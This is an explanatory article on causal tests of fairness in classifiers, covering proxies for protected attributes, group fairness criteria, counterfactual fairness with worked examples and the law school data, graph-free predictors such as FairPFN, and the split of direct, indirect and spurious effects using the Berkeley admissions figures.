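# Causal tests of fairness in classifiers, and measuring reliance on a protected attribute by changing a proxy

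## Protected attributes, proxies and causal models

A causal fairness test checks whether a classifier's output about a person would change if that person's race, sex or other protected attribute, or something that stands in for it, were different. A classifier is a rule, usually fitted to past records, that takes facts about a case and returns one of a few answers, such as approve or refuse. A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic on which the decision should not depend, or should depend only in permitted ways. The usual list comes from statutes, and in the United States it covers race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, according to the Stanford MSE 125 course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, though the exact list varies by statute.

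The obvious precaution is to keep A out of the classifier's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. US credit law requires it, and anyone can check it by reading the list of inputs. But it does much less than people tend to expect, as a simple numerical example can show.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past applicants, 100 from group 0 and 100 from group 1, who live in two postcodes, North and South. Its loan officers approved 90% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, without considering postcode.

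| | Approved in North | Approved in South | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 of 100 |
| Group 1 | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50 of 100 |
| Both groups | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

The lender now trains a classifier to imitate the officers, and gives it the postcode but not race. The classifier can only score each applicant by the past approval rate of their postcode, which is 82% in North and 58% in South. If it approves applicants whose score exceeds the overall rate of 70%, everyone in North gets a loan and nobody in South does. It then approves 80 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1, which widens the officers' gap of 40 percentage points to 60. The size of the gap depends on the cut-off (at 50% the classifier would approve everyone), but the difference between the two scores does not. The scores differ only because postcode is correlated with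 race, since the officers did not use postcode in their decisions.

Postcode is a proxy here, written P. A proxy is a feature or internal representation that carries information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a similar case, in which a bank's data do not record skin colour but its system links the postal code F-67075 with default. Sharma (2026) notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that surnames and occupations can also act as proxies in lending. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings of the attribute. Removing every redundant encoding is rarely an option, because many of them also carry information that is legitimately relevant to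 the decision.

How well the other features predict a protected attribute varies between datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a standard dataset on incomes, and 0.98 for ethnicity in a dataset on crime rates. It was only 0.69 for race in the records of COMPAS, a reoffending risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, use in setting bail.

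They then relabelled every positive case from the disadvantaged group in the training data as negative, roughly as the loan officers did above, and tested on clean labels. On Adult, the gap in true positive rate between the sexes rose from 0.08 to 0.55. On COMPAS, the corresponding gap between races barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.15. That comparison alone would be weak evidence, because datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies. But the team also removed the features most correlated with sex from Adult one at a time, and the damage from false labels shrank as more features were removed.

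Dropping a protected attribute from a model's inputs can widen or narrow the gap between groups' average predictions, depending on what else is in the data, but it does not reliably close the gap. A widely taught demonstration in Stanford MSE 125 simulates 5,000 people with a latent ability z, a protected attribute a, and a ZIP-code-like proxy equal to 0.8z + 0.8a plus noise. A model that uses a, z and the proxy has a gap of 0.105, while a model that uses only the proxy has a gap of 0.147. The chapter concludes that dropping a widened the gap, which slightly overstates the result because the second model also drops z. A model that dropped only a would have a gap of about 0.04, by a rough calculation from the simulation's equations.

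### Two group criteria, and what they miss

If the list of inputs settles so little, one can look at the outputs instead. Group fairness is equality of some statistic of the predictions between groups, and two versions of it recur throughout the literature. Write Ŷ for the classifier's prediction and Y for the true label, for instance whether the applicant would in fact repay. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute:

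Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires independence among people with the same true label:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

A classifier can satisfy either equalized odds or demographic parity without satisfying the other. In the invented counts below, it approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. It fails demographic parity because one group receives 52 approvals and the other receives 31.

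| | Would repay: approved | Would not repay: approved | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 52 of 100 |
| Group 1 | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 31 of 100 |

To equalize approvals by raising group 1's total to 52, the lender must approve 21 more people in that group. Only six of group 1's repayers are without a loan, so at least 15 of the 21 would not repay, and the approval rate among group 1's non-repayers rises from 10% to at least 31%. Under equalized odds, the difference in approval rates between groups equals (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in repayment rates), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This difference is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or the classifier approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate.

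COMPAS fails both criteria. Counting scores of 5 and above as high risk, Stanford MSE 125 finds that COMPAS labels 58% of Black defendants and 33% of White defendants high risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, it labels 42% of Black defendants and 22% of White defendants high risk.

Each criterion has a weakness. Demographic parity lets a lender approve creditworthy applicants in one group and uncreditworthy applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. It also rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups' true outcome rates differ. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, but it depends on the label being accurate, and a label such as re-arrest reflects where the police patrol as well as who offends.

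Hardt and colleagues proved the limitation that matters most here, which their criterion shares with demographic parity. Both criteria are "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of the prediction, the true label and the protected attribute. The proof constructs two worlds. In the first, the groups differ in how often they repay, and the most accurate score adds together a measure tied to repayment and a feature, such as the language spoken at home, that is informative only about the applicant's group. In the second, group membership affects wealth, wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, and the most accurate score is wealth. Only the first score looks, on its face, like racial profiling. Yet with suitably chosen numbers, the joint distribution of score, label and group is identical in the two worlds, so every oblivious test gives the same result for both.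 Access to the features does not help either without assumptions about which of them causes which.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The graph for the loan officers has three nodes: A (group), P (postcode) and D (the officer's decision). Segregated housing gives an arrow A → P and the officers' prejudice gives an arrow A → D, but no arrow joins P and D.

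The graph says what affects what but not how much. A structural causal model adds the quantities. In the notation of Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, it consists of observed variables V, background factors U that nothing in V causes, and a function for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and its background factors. With 0 for North and 1 for South, the officers' world is:

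- A = U_A, where U_A is 0 or 1 with equal chance.
- P = A, except that for one person in five (those with U_P = 1) P = 1 − A.
- D = 1 if U_D is below 0.9 − 0.4A, and 0 otherwise, where U_D is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

U_D represents everything else about the applicant that influenced the officer, with low values favourable. Running these equations many times produces the first table above, up to chance variation.

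An intervention, written do(P = p), replaces the equation for P with the constant p and leaves every other equation unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an espresso machine to illustrate how intervening on a variable differs from observing it. The barometer reading is good evidence of the boiler pressure, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero does not change that pressure.

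### Seeing, setting and supposing

With the model in hand, three questions about postcode that ordinary speech runs together come apart.

In the table, officers approve 82% of the people who live in North and 58% of those who live in South. The North rate is Pr(D = 1 | P = North). It describes the people who actually live there, most of whom belong to group 0.

Pr(D = 1 | do(P = North)) is the approval rate if everyone lived in North. Half of this population is in group 0 and half in group 1, and the officers approve 90% of one group and 50% of the other, so the rate is 70%. It is also 70% under do(P = South), so postcode has no effect on the officers' decisions, although it is correlated with them. The classifier trained to imitate the officers approves everyone under do(P = North) and no one under do(P = South). Training has therefore made postcode the cause of the classifier's decisions.

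Equal rates can also hide an effect. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. In the example, critics accuse it of punishing teachers whose classes start the year with low scores. The records show a firing rate of 5.8% for teachers of both low-scoring and high-scoring classes. But the school's neighbourhood affects both the class's level and the firing decision. The system fires 25% of teachers who have a low-scoring class in a rich neighbourhood, but such classes are scarce, so they have little effect on the overall rate for teachers of low-scoring classes. Intervening on the class's level in this causal graph amounts to weighting the two neighbourhoods by their share of all schools, which gives firing rates of 13% for teachers of low-scoring classes and 4.4%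 for teachers of high-scoring ones.

The last question is whether an applicant from group 1, living in South, who was refused would have been approved had she lived in North. This is a counterfactual, so her background factors stay as they were. The officers would still have refused her, since postcode does not enter their equation, but the classifier would have approved her. We can also ask whether the officers would have approved her had she belonged to group 0. Her refusal shows that her U_D was at least 0.5, and a member of group 0 gets the loan if U_D is below 0.9, so the chance is 0.4 out of 0.5, or 80%. This is lower than the 90% for the population as a whole under do(A = 0) because the counterfactual takes her refusal into account, which is a sign that her application was somewhat weaker than average.

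We can answer questions about what is observed from records alone. Predicting the effect of setting a variable also requires the causal graph, and sometimes the graph shows that no amount of observational data is enough. Working out what would have happened to one individual if something had been different generally requires the structural equations, and two reasonable people may disagree about those while agreeing on every recorded frequency. A classifier is easier to test than a loan officer in one respect, because a tester can change an input and run it again. But she can't learn from the classifier which other inputs should have changed too.

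### What a tester must decide

Before running anything, then, a tester has four choices to make, and the data make none of them for her.

Anyone who uses a causal model to test a classifier for fairness must say which influences of the protected attribute count as unfair. In the wealth example of Hardt and colleagues, race affects the score only through wealth. Someone might object to the score because they see the difference in wealth as a product of injustice, or accept it because they think a lender may always ask about money. Counterfactual fairness is one of several ways to decide which influences are unfair. It requires that an individual's prediction have the same distribution as it would if their protected attribute had been different.

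She must also choose whether to change the attribute itself or a proxy for it. Changing a proxy is often much easier and is the natural test for proxy discrimination, but the result applies only to that proxy. For example, a classifier that ignores postcode may still depend on surname.

The test also requires choosing a value to change the proxy to. With two postcodes, the only option is to switch to the other one. The choice is not obvious in the Stanford MSE 125 simulation, where the proxy averages 0 in one group and 0.8 in the other. Setting everyone's proxy to 0 gives everyone the typical value of the first group, so 0 is not a neutral reference value, although it looks like one. Setting it to the overall average of 0.4 gives everyone a value typical of neither group.

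The choice of what to hold fixed can reverse the result of a causal test. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that sets prices using the colour of the car, not the customer's race. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than others. Changing a customer's race while holding the car's colour fixed does not change the price. But if the test holds her aggressiveness fixed and lets the colour change with her race, the price changes, because the insurer is charging her for a colour preference unrelated to her driving. In the linear version of the example, adding race to the insurer's regression fixes this by letting the model separate the part of colour that reflects aggression from the part that reflects race, but a rule against using race as an input would prevent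 that correction.

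## Counterfactual fairness and how to compute it for one person

In the car insurance example, the answer depended on whether the tester held the colour of the car fixed or let it change with the customer's race. Counterfactual fairness provides a general rule for that choice. The tester changes the protected attribute, recomputes everything about the person that it causes, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the prediction changes.

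### The definition, symbol by symbol

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x and every value a of the protected attribute,

Pr(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. The symbols mean the following:

- A is the protected attribute. The person's actual value is a, and a′ is a value she might have had instead.
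- X stands for her other recorded features, and x for their actual values.
- U stands for her background factors.
- Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction that results from setting A to a′, leaving U alone, and letting the change run through the structural equations.

The condition after the vertical bar is the same on both sides. It describes the person as she actually is, and we use it only to infer her background factors, U. The definition compares probabilities because U often can't be inferred with certainty from a person's features. When it can, and the predictor is deterministic, the two predictions must be equal. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) explain the definition informally as meaning that, given what we know about this person, we would have predicted the same thing had her protected attribute been different.

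Counterfactual fairness must hold for each person separately. A weaker test would compare the average prediction under do(A = a) with the average under do(A = a′). But a predictor could pass that test while treating half the population much worse because of their race and the other half much better, since the two effects would cancel. Kusner and colleagues reject the weaker test for this reason. They add that anyone who sees equal averages and insists that no effects are cancelling is already making a counterfactual claim.

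### Three steps for one person

Suppose a test score follows the equation X = 2A + U, so being in group 1 adds two points, and a model predicts 0.5X. Take a person in group 0 who scored 5. The computation has three steps, which the causal literature calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background factors from the data. Since 5 = 2 × 0 + U, her U is 5.
2. Set A to the other value, 1, whatever its usual causes.
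3. Recompute the features and the prediction with the same U. Her score becomes 2 × 1 + 5 = 7, and the prediction moves from 2.5 to 3.5.

The model is therefore not counterfactually fair. A model that predicts 0.5U gives the same prediction in both worlds, because U is 5 in each. Nobody observes U directly, but under this equation U = X − 2A, so the fair model can compute it from the score and the group. The table compares both models with a cruder test, in which the tester switches A and keeps the score fixed.

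| Prediction | Actual: A = 0, X = 5 | Counterfactual: A = 1, X = 7 | Only A switched: A = 1, X = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5X | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5(X − 2A) = 0.5U | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The crude test wrongly passes the model that ignores A and wrongly fails the one that uses A to remove the group's advantage. This happens because someone in group 1 with a score of 5 has U = 3, so the test compares the person we started with to a different person with the same score.

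A classifier's decision changes only if the prediction crosses a cut-off. If the lender or school accepts everyone with a prediction of at least 3, our person goes from refused to accepted when A changes. Someone in group 0 with U = 7 is accepted in both worlds, and someone with U = 2 is refused in both. In either group, only people with U from 4 up to 6 get a different decision when A changes, so someone who tests the three steps on a few people may well miss the problem.

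When the features do not determine U, the first step gives a probability distribution over its possible values. The tester draws many values from this distribution, carries out the other two steps for each, and compares the resulting distributions of predictions.

She must also decide whether to use the decision itself as evidence about U. The earlier calculation about the loan officers used the applicant's refusal, and found an 80% chance that they would have approved her had she belonged to group 0. The definition above conditions only on the applicant's features and group, which gives her a 50% chance of approval as a member of group 1 and a 90% chance had she belonged to group 0. Kusner and colleagues leave the decision out because they want to design a predictor, and a decision that nobody has made yet can't be evidence. They accept that conditioning on the decision is useful for assessing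 an existing process, which is often what a tester is doing.

### Why non-descendants of the protected attribute are safe

A descendant of A is any variable that can be reached from A by following arrows in the causal graph, and every other variable is a non-descendant. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps. Abduction gives one distribution for U, which is used in both worlds. Action replaces only the equation for A. Prediction recomputes each variable, but a non-descendant's equation contains neither A nor any descendant of A, so the non-descendant comes out the same in both worlds, as does any function of non-descendants.

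A predictor can also be fair when it uses A and descendants of A. For example, 0.5(X − 2A) uses both A and the score X, which is a descendant of A, but it is fair because the two influences cancel exactly. Adding race to the car insurer's regression can make it fair in the same way. If the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, where U is aggressiveness, then regressing Y on both X and A gives the prediction (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which simplifies to γU. Regressing Y on X alone gives a multiple of X, which changes whenever A does.

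However, the fix works only with that graph. If the protected attribute also affects the outcome directly, so that Y = γU + ηA, the same regression also fits ηA and is unfair. The fix also fails if the feature affects the outcome. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts arrests from where people live. Segregated housing makes the neighbourhood depend on race, and heavier policing makes arrests depend on the neighbourhood, so an accurate prediction of arrests will depend on race.

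If A causes Y, even a perfect prediction of Y is not counterfactually fair. The definition is stricter here than equalized odds, which always permits a perfect predictor. Someone who thinks part of A's influence is legitimate will find counterfactual fairness too strict, and path-based definitions are designed to allow that part.

Oddly, it also lets a predictor use the causes of A, since they are not descendants of A. For example, if race is protected and the mother's race is not, a predictor may use the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the mistake is in the list of protected attributes, which should include the causes of anything on it.

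### Three levels of causal assumption

To build a fair predictor from training data, Kusner and colleagues first draw many possible values of U for each person, given that person's features and protected attribute. They then fit an ordinary predictor to the draws and to any observed non-descendants of A. For a new applicant, they repeat the draws and report the average prediction. This procedure requires a causal model, for which they distinguish three levels of assumption.

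At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed features that are not descendants of A. The modeller needs to know which features those are, but not the rest of the causal structure. When A is race or sex, there may be few such features, or none.

At Level 2, the modeller assumes that hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, partly determine the observed features. The features then give information about the hidden variables but don't determine their exact values.

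Level 3 has fully deterministic equations, usually with an additive error, meaning that each feature equals a function of its causes plus a term for everything else. Subtracting the function's value from the observed value gives the error term exactly, as in the worked example, and this term can be an input to the predictor. Level 3 extracts the most information from the features but requires the strongest assumption.

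Data can rule out some of these models but can't identify the right one. Suppose that in the worked example U is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that a second model keeps X = U for group 0 but changes X = 2 + U for group 1 to X = 2 + (10 − U). Scores in group 1 are still spread evenly from 2 to 12, so both models predict the same scores for each group, even if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random. But a person in group 0 who scored 3 has a counterfactual score of 5 under the original model and 9 under the second. The second model is strange, because the people who would score highest in one group would score lowest in the other, but only judgement can reject it, since the scores fit both models equally well. Kusner and colleagues say that such assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, and that modellers should treat them as provisional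 conjectures.

### The law school experiment

Their main test used a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. The survey records each student's race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and average first-year grade. The task was to predict the first-year grade without unfair influence from race or sex. The team trained models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest.

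They believed that race and sex affect all three academic measures, so they had no features to use at Level 1. At Level 2, they assumed that GPA, LSAT and first-year grade each depend on race, sex and a hidden variable K, for knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. They estimated K for each student, predicted the first-year grade from K alone, and called the result Fair K. At Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from each student's actual scores, and predicted the first-year grade from the residuals. They called this Fair Add. The table gives the root mean squared error on the test students, in the units of the first-year grade.

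| Predictor | Inputs | Error | Increase over full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 | 2.4% |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 | 5.2% |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 6.4% |

For a school that may not use race at all, the relevant comparison is with the unaware predictor. Compared with that predictor, error is 2.7% higher with Fair Add and 3.9% higher with Fair K. These increases look small, but the comparison doesn't include the error from giving every student the same prediction, so it is hard to say how much of the useful information in GPA and LSAT the fair predictors kept.

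To test whether the other two predictors were unfair, the team took the Level 2 model as true, generated students with their actual and their counterfactual race or sex, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. With the full predictor, the distribution shifted for every change of race they tried. The unaware predictor showed the same pattern but was closer to fair. Both predictors passed the test for sex, with neither distribution shifting much, because the fitted model contained almost no effect of sex. Its coefficients for GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and its coefficient for the LSAT was 1.1 for both.

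The experiment measures how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair if the causal model is right. It can't show that the model is right, and Fair K is fair by construction. Kusner and colleagues defend this approach as normal in causal inference, where researchers usually assess methods on data that fit the methods' assumptions. That seems reasonable for a paper introducing a definition, but someone testing a real admissions system can't assume that the data fit the causal model.

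Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) used the same example in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* to question what the computed counterfactuals mean. In the law school models, each student's background factors are independent of race and sex, and nothing causes race or sex. So if the men in the data had been born female, their grades would have had the same distribution as the women's. Statisticians call this ignorability, and they are normally comfortable assuming it only in a randomised trial.

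People who apply to law school are not a random sample. If society steers women away from law, some of the men who applied would not have done so if they had been born female, and might never have taken the LSAT. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine a disability that halves the hours a person can study. Someone who has it and still earns the grades to apply would probably have been exceptional without it. But if she is typical of the applicants with the disability, the model predicts that without it she would have had the grades of a typical applicant who doesn't have it. A predictor that is "fair" by this model therefore doesn't account for how well she did with half the study time.

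Fawkes and colleagues could rule out every model of this kind for some datasets. In Adult, the income dataset, women appear at 0.475 times the rate of men, relative to their numbers in the population. The counterfactuals are right only if each woman's chance of inclusion is 0.475 times the chance she would have had as a man, so her chance can't be higher than 0.475. But Adult includes every census respondent who meets a few fixed conditions, such as earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who meets them has a chance of 1. This proof assumes that ignorability holds for sex in the whole population, which is plausible because sex at birth is close to random. Fawkes and colleagues do not make that assumption for race.

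On another reading, the counterfactual concerns only whether the school would accept the same applicant if she were a man at the moment of application. Her GPA and LSAT score already exist by then, so a tester who means this should leave them unchanged, which is the crude test from the worked example. Fawkes and colleagues argue that if neither reading works, a fair predictor of this kind achieves demographic parity among the people in the data.

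### Redrawing the noise

In the three steps above, the person keeps all of her background factors, including luck. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, keep only her latent ability, V, and resample the rest. They reason that a distracting neighbour on the day of the homework is not part of who the student is, so the distraction need not carry over to the counterfactual world.

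Suppose the score is X = 2A + V + E, where E is luck, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and other records reveal V. Our person in group 0 with a score of 5 has V = 4 and E = 1. If the tester keeps her luck fixed, her counterfactual score is 7. If the tester redraws it, her counterfactual score is 5 or 7 with equal chance. The tester should compare that result with a redraw in her own group, which gives 3 or 5, rather than with her actual score of 5, because a fresh draw could change her score even without a change of group.

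If the noise is redrawn, counterfactual fairness requires that people of equal ability have the same distribution of predictions in every group. This is easier to check from data but also easier to satisfy. For example, a contrived predictor could give 0.5(V + E) in group 0 and 0.5(V − E) in group 1. At V = 4, both groups get 1.5 or 2.5 with equal chance, so the predictor meets this requirement. But if our person keeps her luck, her prediction falls from 2.5 to 1.5 when her group changes.

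The predictor that Generali Lince and colleagues build would not normally do this. It takes an existing model's predictions and uses them to rank each student among those of the same group and ability. It then gives her the average, across groups, of the predictions at that rank. As long as luck raises the original prediction in every group, a lucky student stays lucky in the counterfactual world.

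On the law school data, restricted to Black and White students, this brought the error to 5.4% above that of an unconstrained model, compared with 8.6% for Fair K. The error is lower than Fair K's because this approach uses information in the features beyond ability. By the paper's measure, 0.9% of the original unfairness remained, compared with 0.15% for Fair K.

These results assume that the features and the group determine V exactly, and that the tester knows how to recover it. When the team estimated V with a neural network instead of the Level 2 model, 20% of the measured unfairness remained with their method and 40% with Fair K. If group membership biases the estimate of ability, treating people with the same estimate equally will preserve that bias.

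### Predicting without a supplied graph

Another line of work tries to spare the user from writing down a causal model. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on tables of simulated people. For each table, a small random network serves as the structural equations. The simulation first generates features and outcomes under the protected attribute's influence. It then cuts every arrow out of the protected attribute and generates the outcomes again. The transformer receives the biased table and learns to predict the outcomes generated without those arrows.

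FairPFN was trained on about 1.5 million such simulated mechanisms. A user can then give it a real table, say which column is protected, and get predictions without further training. The outcomes it was trained to predict depend only on non-descendants of A, so they are counterfactually fair. On a new table, its predictions are fair only to the extent that it infers the table's causal structure correctly.

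The training target appears to matter more than the causal simulations. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, studied TabPFN, a related model that also learned from simulated causal data but has no fairness target. It was accurate, but its improvements in group fairness were moderate and inconsistent. On a heart disease dataset, it was more accurate than logistic regression (0.96 against 0.84) but had a larger demographic parity gap for one of the two protected attributes (0.30 against 0.23). The study did not measure counterfactual fairness, so this evidence is only indirect.

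Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 simulated datasets whose true equations they knew. The average effect of the protected attribute on FairPFN's predictions stayed roughly between −0.2 and 0.2, and most of the extreme values came from datasets with fewer than 250 people. On the law school and Adult data, the average effect was below 0.01.

The effects on individuals were larger. For law students, the biggest change in a person's predicted probability was under 0.05. For Adult, the paper reports a biggest change of under 0.2 in its main text, but an appendix caption gives 0.75, with an average of 0.01. If the higher figure is right, at least one person's prediction depended heavily on race even though the average change was small.

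FairPFN assumes that there is only one protected attribute, that it has two values, and that no other variable in the data causes it. In tests where the attribute did have a cause, or where there were other protected attributes, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. On the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, its predictions were more strongly correlated with sex than the unfair baseline's were.

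Evaluating FairPFN on real data also required a graph. To compute counterfactual versions of the law students, the team assumed the graph of Kusner and colleagues with two extra arrows, from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to the first-year grade. A user can therefore get predictions without a graph, but needs a graph or another source of counterfactuals to check whether those predictions are counterfactually fair.

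If the counterfactuals are available, averaging each person's actual and counterfactual predictions is a simple way to make a predictor fair. Robertson and colleagues used this as a baseline. In the worked example, it gives 3, the average of 2.5 and 3.5, whichever group the person belongs to. On the simulated data, where the counterfactuals were exact, averaging had a lower error than predicting from the background factors.

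*CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer to predict the counterfactuals themselves, again without a graph and with the person's noise held fixed. The model is not specific to fairness. It had the lowest error on six of seven standard simulated datasets. It assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise.

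Even then, one person can have several counterfactuals that fit the data equally well. Han and colleagues take three variables, each with variance 1 and each pair correlated at 0.5, which can be causally ordered in six ways. If we raise one variable by 1 for some person, her outcome does not change under three of the orderings, rises by 1/2 under two, and rises by 1/3 under the last. More data cannot distinguish these orderings, so CAFE returns a distribution over the three answers.

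The ambiguity disappears if we assume that nothing else in the data causes the variable we change, as most fairness models do for race and sex. Only the two orderings that start with that variable then remain, and both give 1/2. Getting a single answer in this example therefore depends entirely on that assumption, and a tester who makes it for a selected sample, such as law school applicants, has to answer the objection from Fawkes and colleagues.

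A tester who is unsure of the graph can also report a range for a fairness measure. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) describes how to bound the measure across the graphs that remain plausible. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) puts confidence bounds on such measures by estimating the graph many times from resampled data.

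## Separating direct, indirect and spurious effects when the causal graph may be wrong

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the protected attribute as unfair, but people often object to some of those effects and accept others. The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reports that 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and that the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The gap looks very different within departments, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest.

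| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in the other two. Their overall rate was lower because more than half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

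Gender could affect the decision directly, if a committee treats the same application differently depending on the applicant's gender. It could also affect the decision through the applicant's choice of department. Many people accept the route through department, since applicants choose where to apply and a competitive department is hard for everyone to enter. But the university decides how many places each department has, and someone who thinks it neglects the subjects women choose would object to this route. A causal model can measure the two routes separately, but the tester has to judge whether each is permissible. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) points out that this depends on the domain and on what the variables mean.

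### Splitting a gap into its parts

Suppose a university has two departments. The easier one admits 50% of men and 52% of women, and the harder one admits 20% of men and 22% of women. The harder department draws 30% of the men who apply and 70% of the women. The university therefore admits 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41% of men and 0.3 × 52 + 0.7 × 22 = 31% of women, a gap of −10 points.

We can split the gap by imagining applicants who choose departments in the same proportions as women but are treated as men. The university would admit 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29% of them. Going from the men's rate of 41% to 29% changes only where people apply, so the effect through department choice is −12 points. Going from 29% to the women's rate of 31% changes only how departments treat applicants, so the direct effect is +2 points.

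The general version needs some notation. A mediator, written W, is a variable on a route from the protected attribute to the decision, such as the department. Write Ŷ(a, W(a′)) for the decision about a person whom the decision-maker treats as a member of group a, but whose mediators have the values they would have had in group a′. Ŷ(a) is short for Ŷ(a, W(a)). Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, define three effects of a change from a₀ to a₁:

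- Direct: DE(a₀→a₁ | a) = Pr(Ŷ(a₁, W(a₀)) = 1 | A = a) − Pr(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | A = a)
- Indirect: IE(a₀→a₁ | a) = Pr(Ŷ(a₀, W(a₁)) = 1 | A = a) − Pr(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | A = a)
- Spurious: SE(a₀→a₁) = Pr(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | A = a₁) − Pr(Ŷ(a₀) = 1 | A = a₀)

They also prove that these add up to the observed gap:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a₁) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a₀) = SE(a₀→a₁) + IE(a₀→a₁ | a₁) − DE(a₁→a₀ | a₁).

The total effect is the indirect effect of changing a₀ to a₁ minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from a₁ to a₀. In the example, men are a₀ and women are a₁. The indirect effect is 29 − 41 = −12 points. The reversed direct effect is 29 − 31 = −2 points, meaning that women would lose 2 points if the departments treated them as men. The total effect is therefore −12 − (−2) = −10 points.

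A spurious effect comes from something associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. Suppose a risk score does not use race, and labels 60% of people under 30 and 20% of older people as high risk. If 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 are under 30, the score labels 44% of group 1 and 36% of group 0 as high risk. Changing someone's race would not change their age, so the whole 8-point gap is spurious, even though people in group 1 are still labeled high risk more often.

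In the two-department example it makes no difference whether we change the applicants' departments first or their treatment first, because women do 2 points better in both. At Berkeley the order matters a lot, because women's biggest advantage was in department A, where many men and few women applied. If we average the differences between women's and men's admission rates in the six departments, women are about 7 points ahead when we weight each department by the number of men who applied, but the difference is almost exactly zero when we weight by the number of women. The University of Pennsylvania page weights by all applicants and gets 43% for women and 39% for men. These are all reasonable estimates of a direct effect, but for different groups of people, so a tester should say which group she means.

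### From definitions to estimates

Applying these definitions to real data requires deciding which variables are mediators and which are confounders. Confounders account for an association between the protected attribute and the decision but are not effects of the attribute. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) offer a template, the standard fairness model, that sorts variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome. The user does not have to specify how the confounders affect each other or how the mediators affect each other. For COMPAS, where race is the protected attribute, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and gender as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators.

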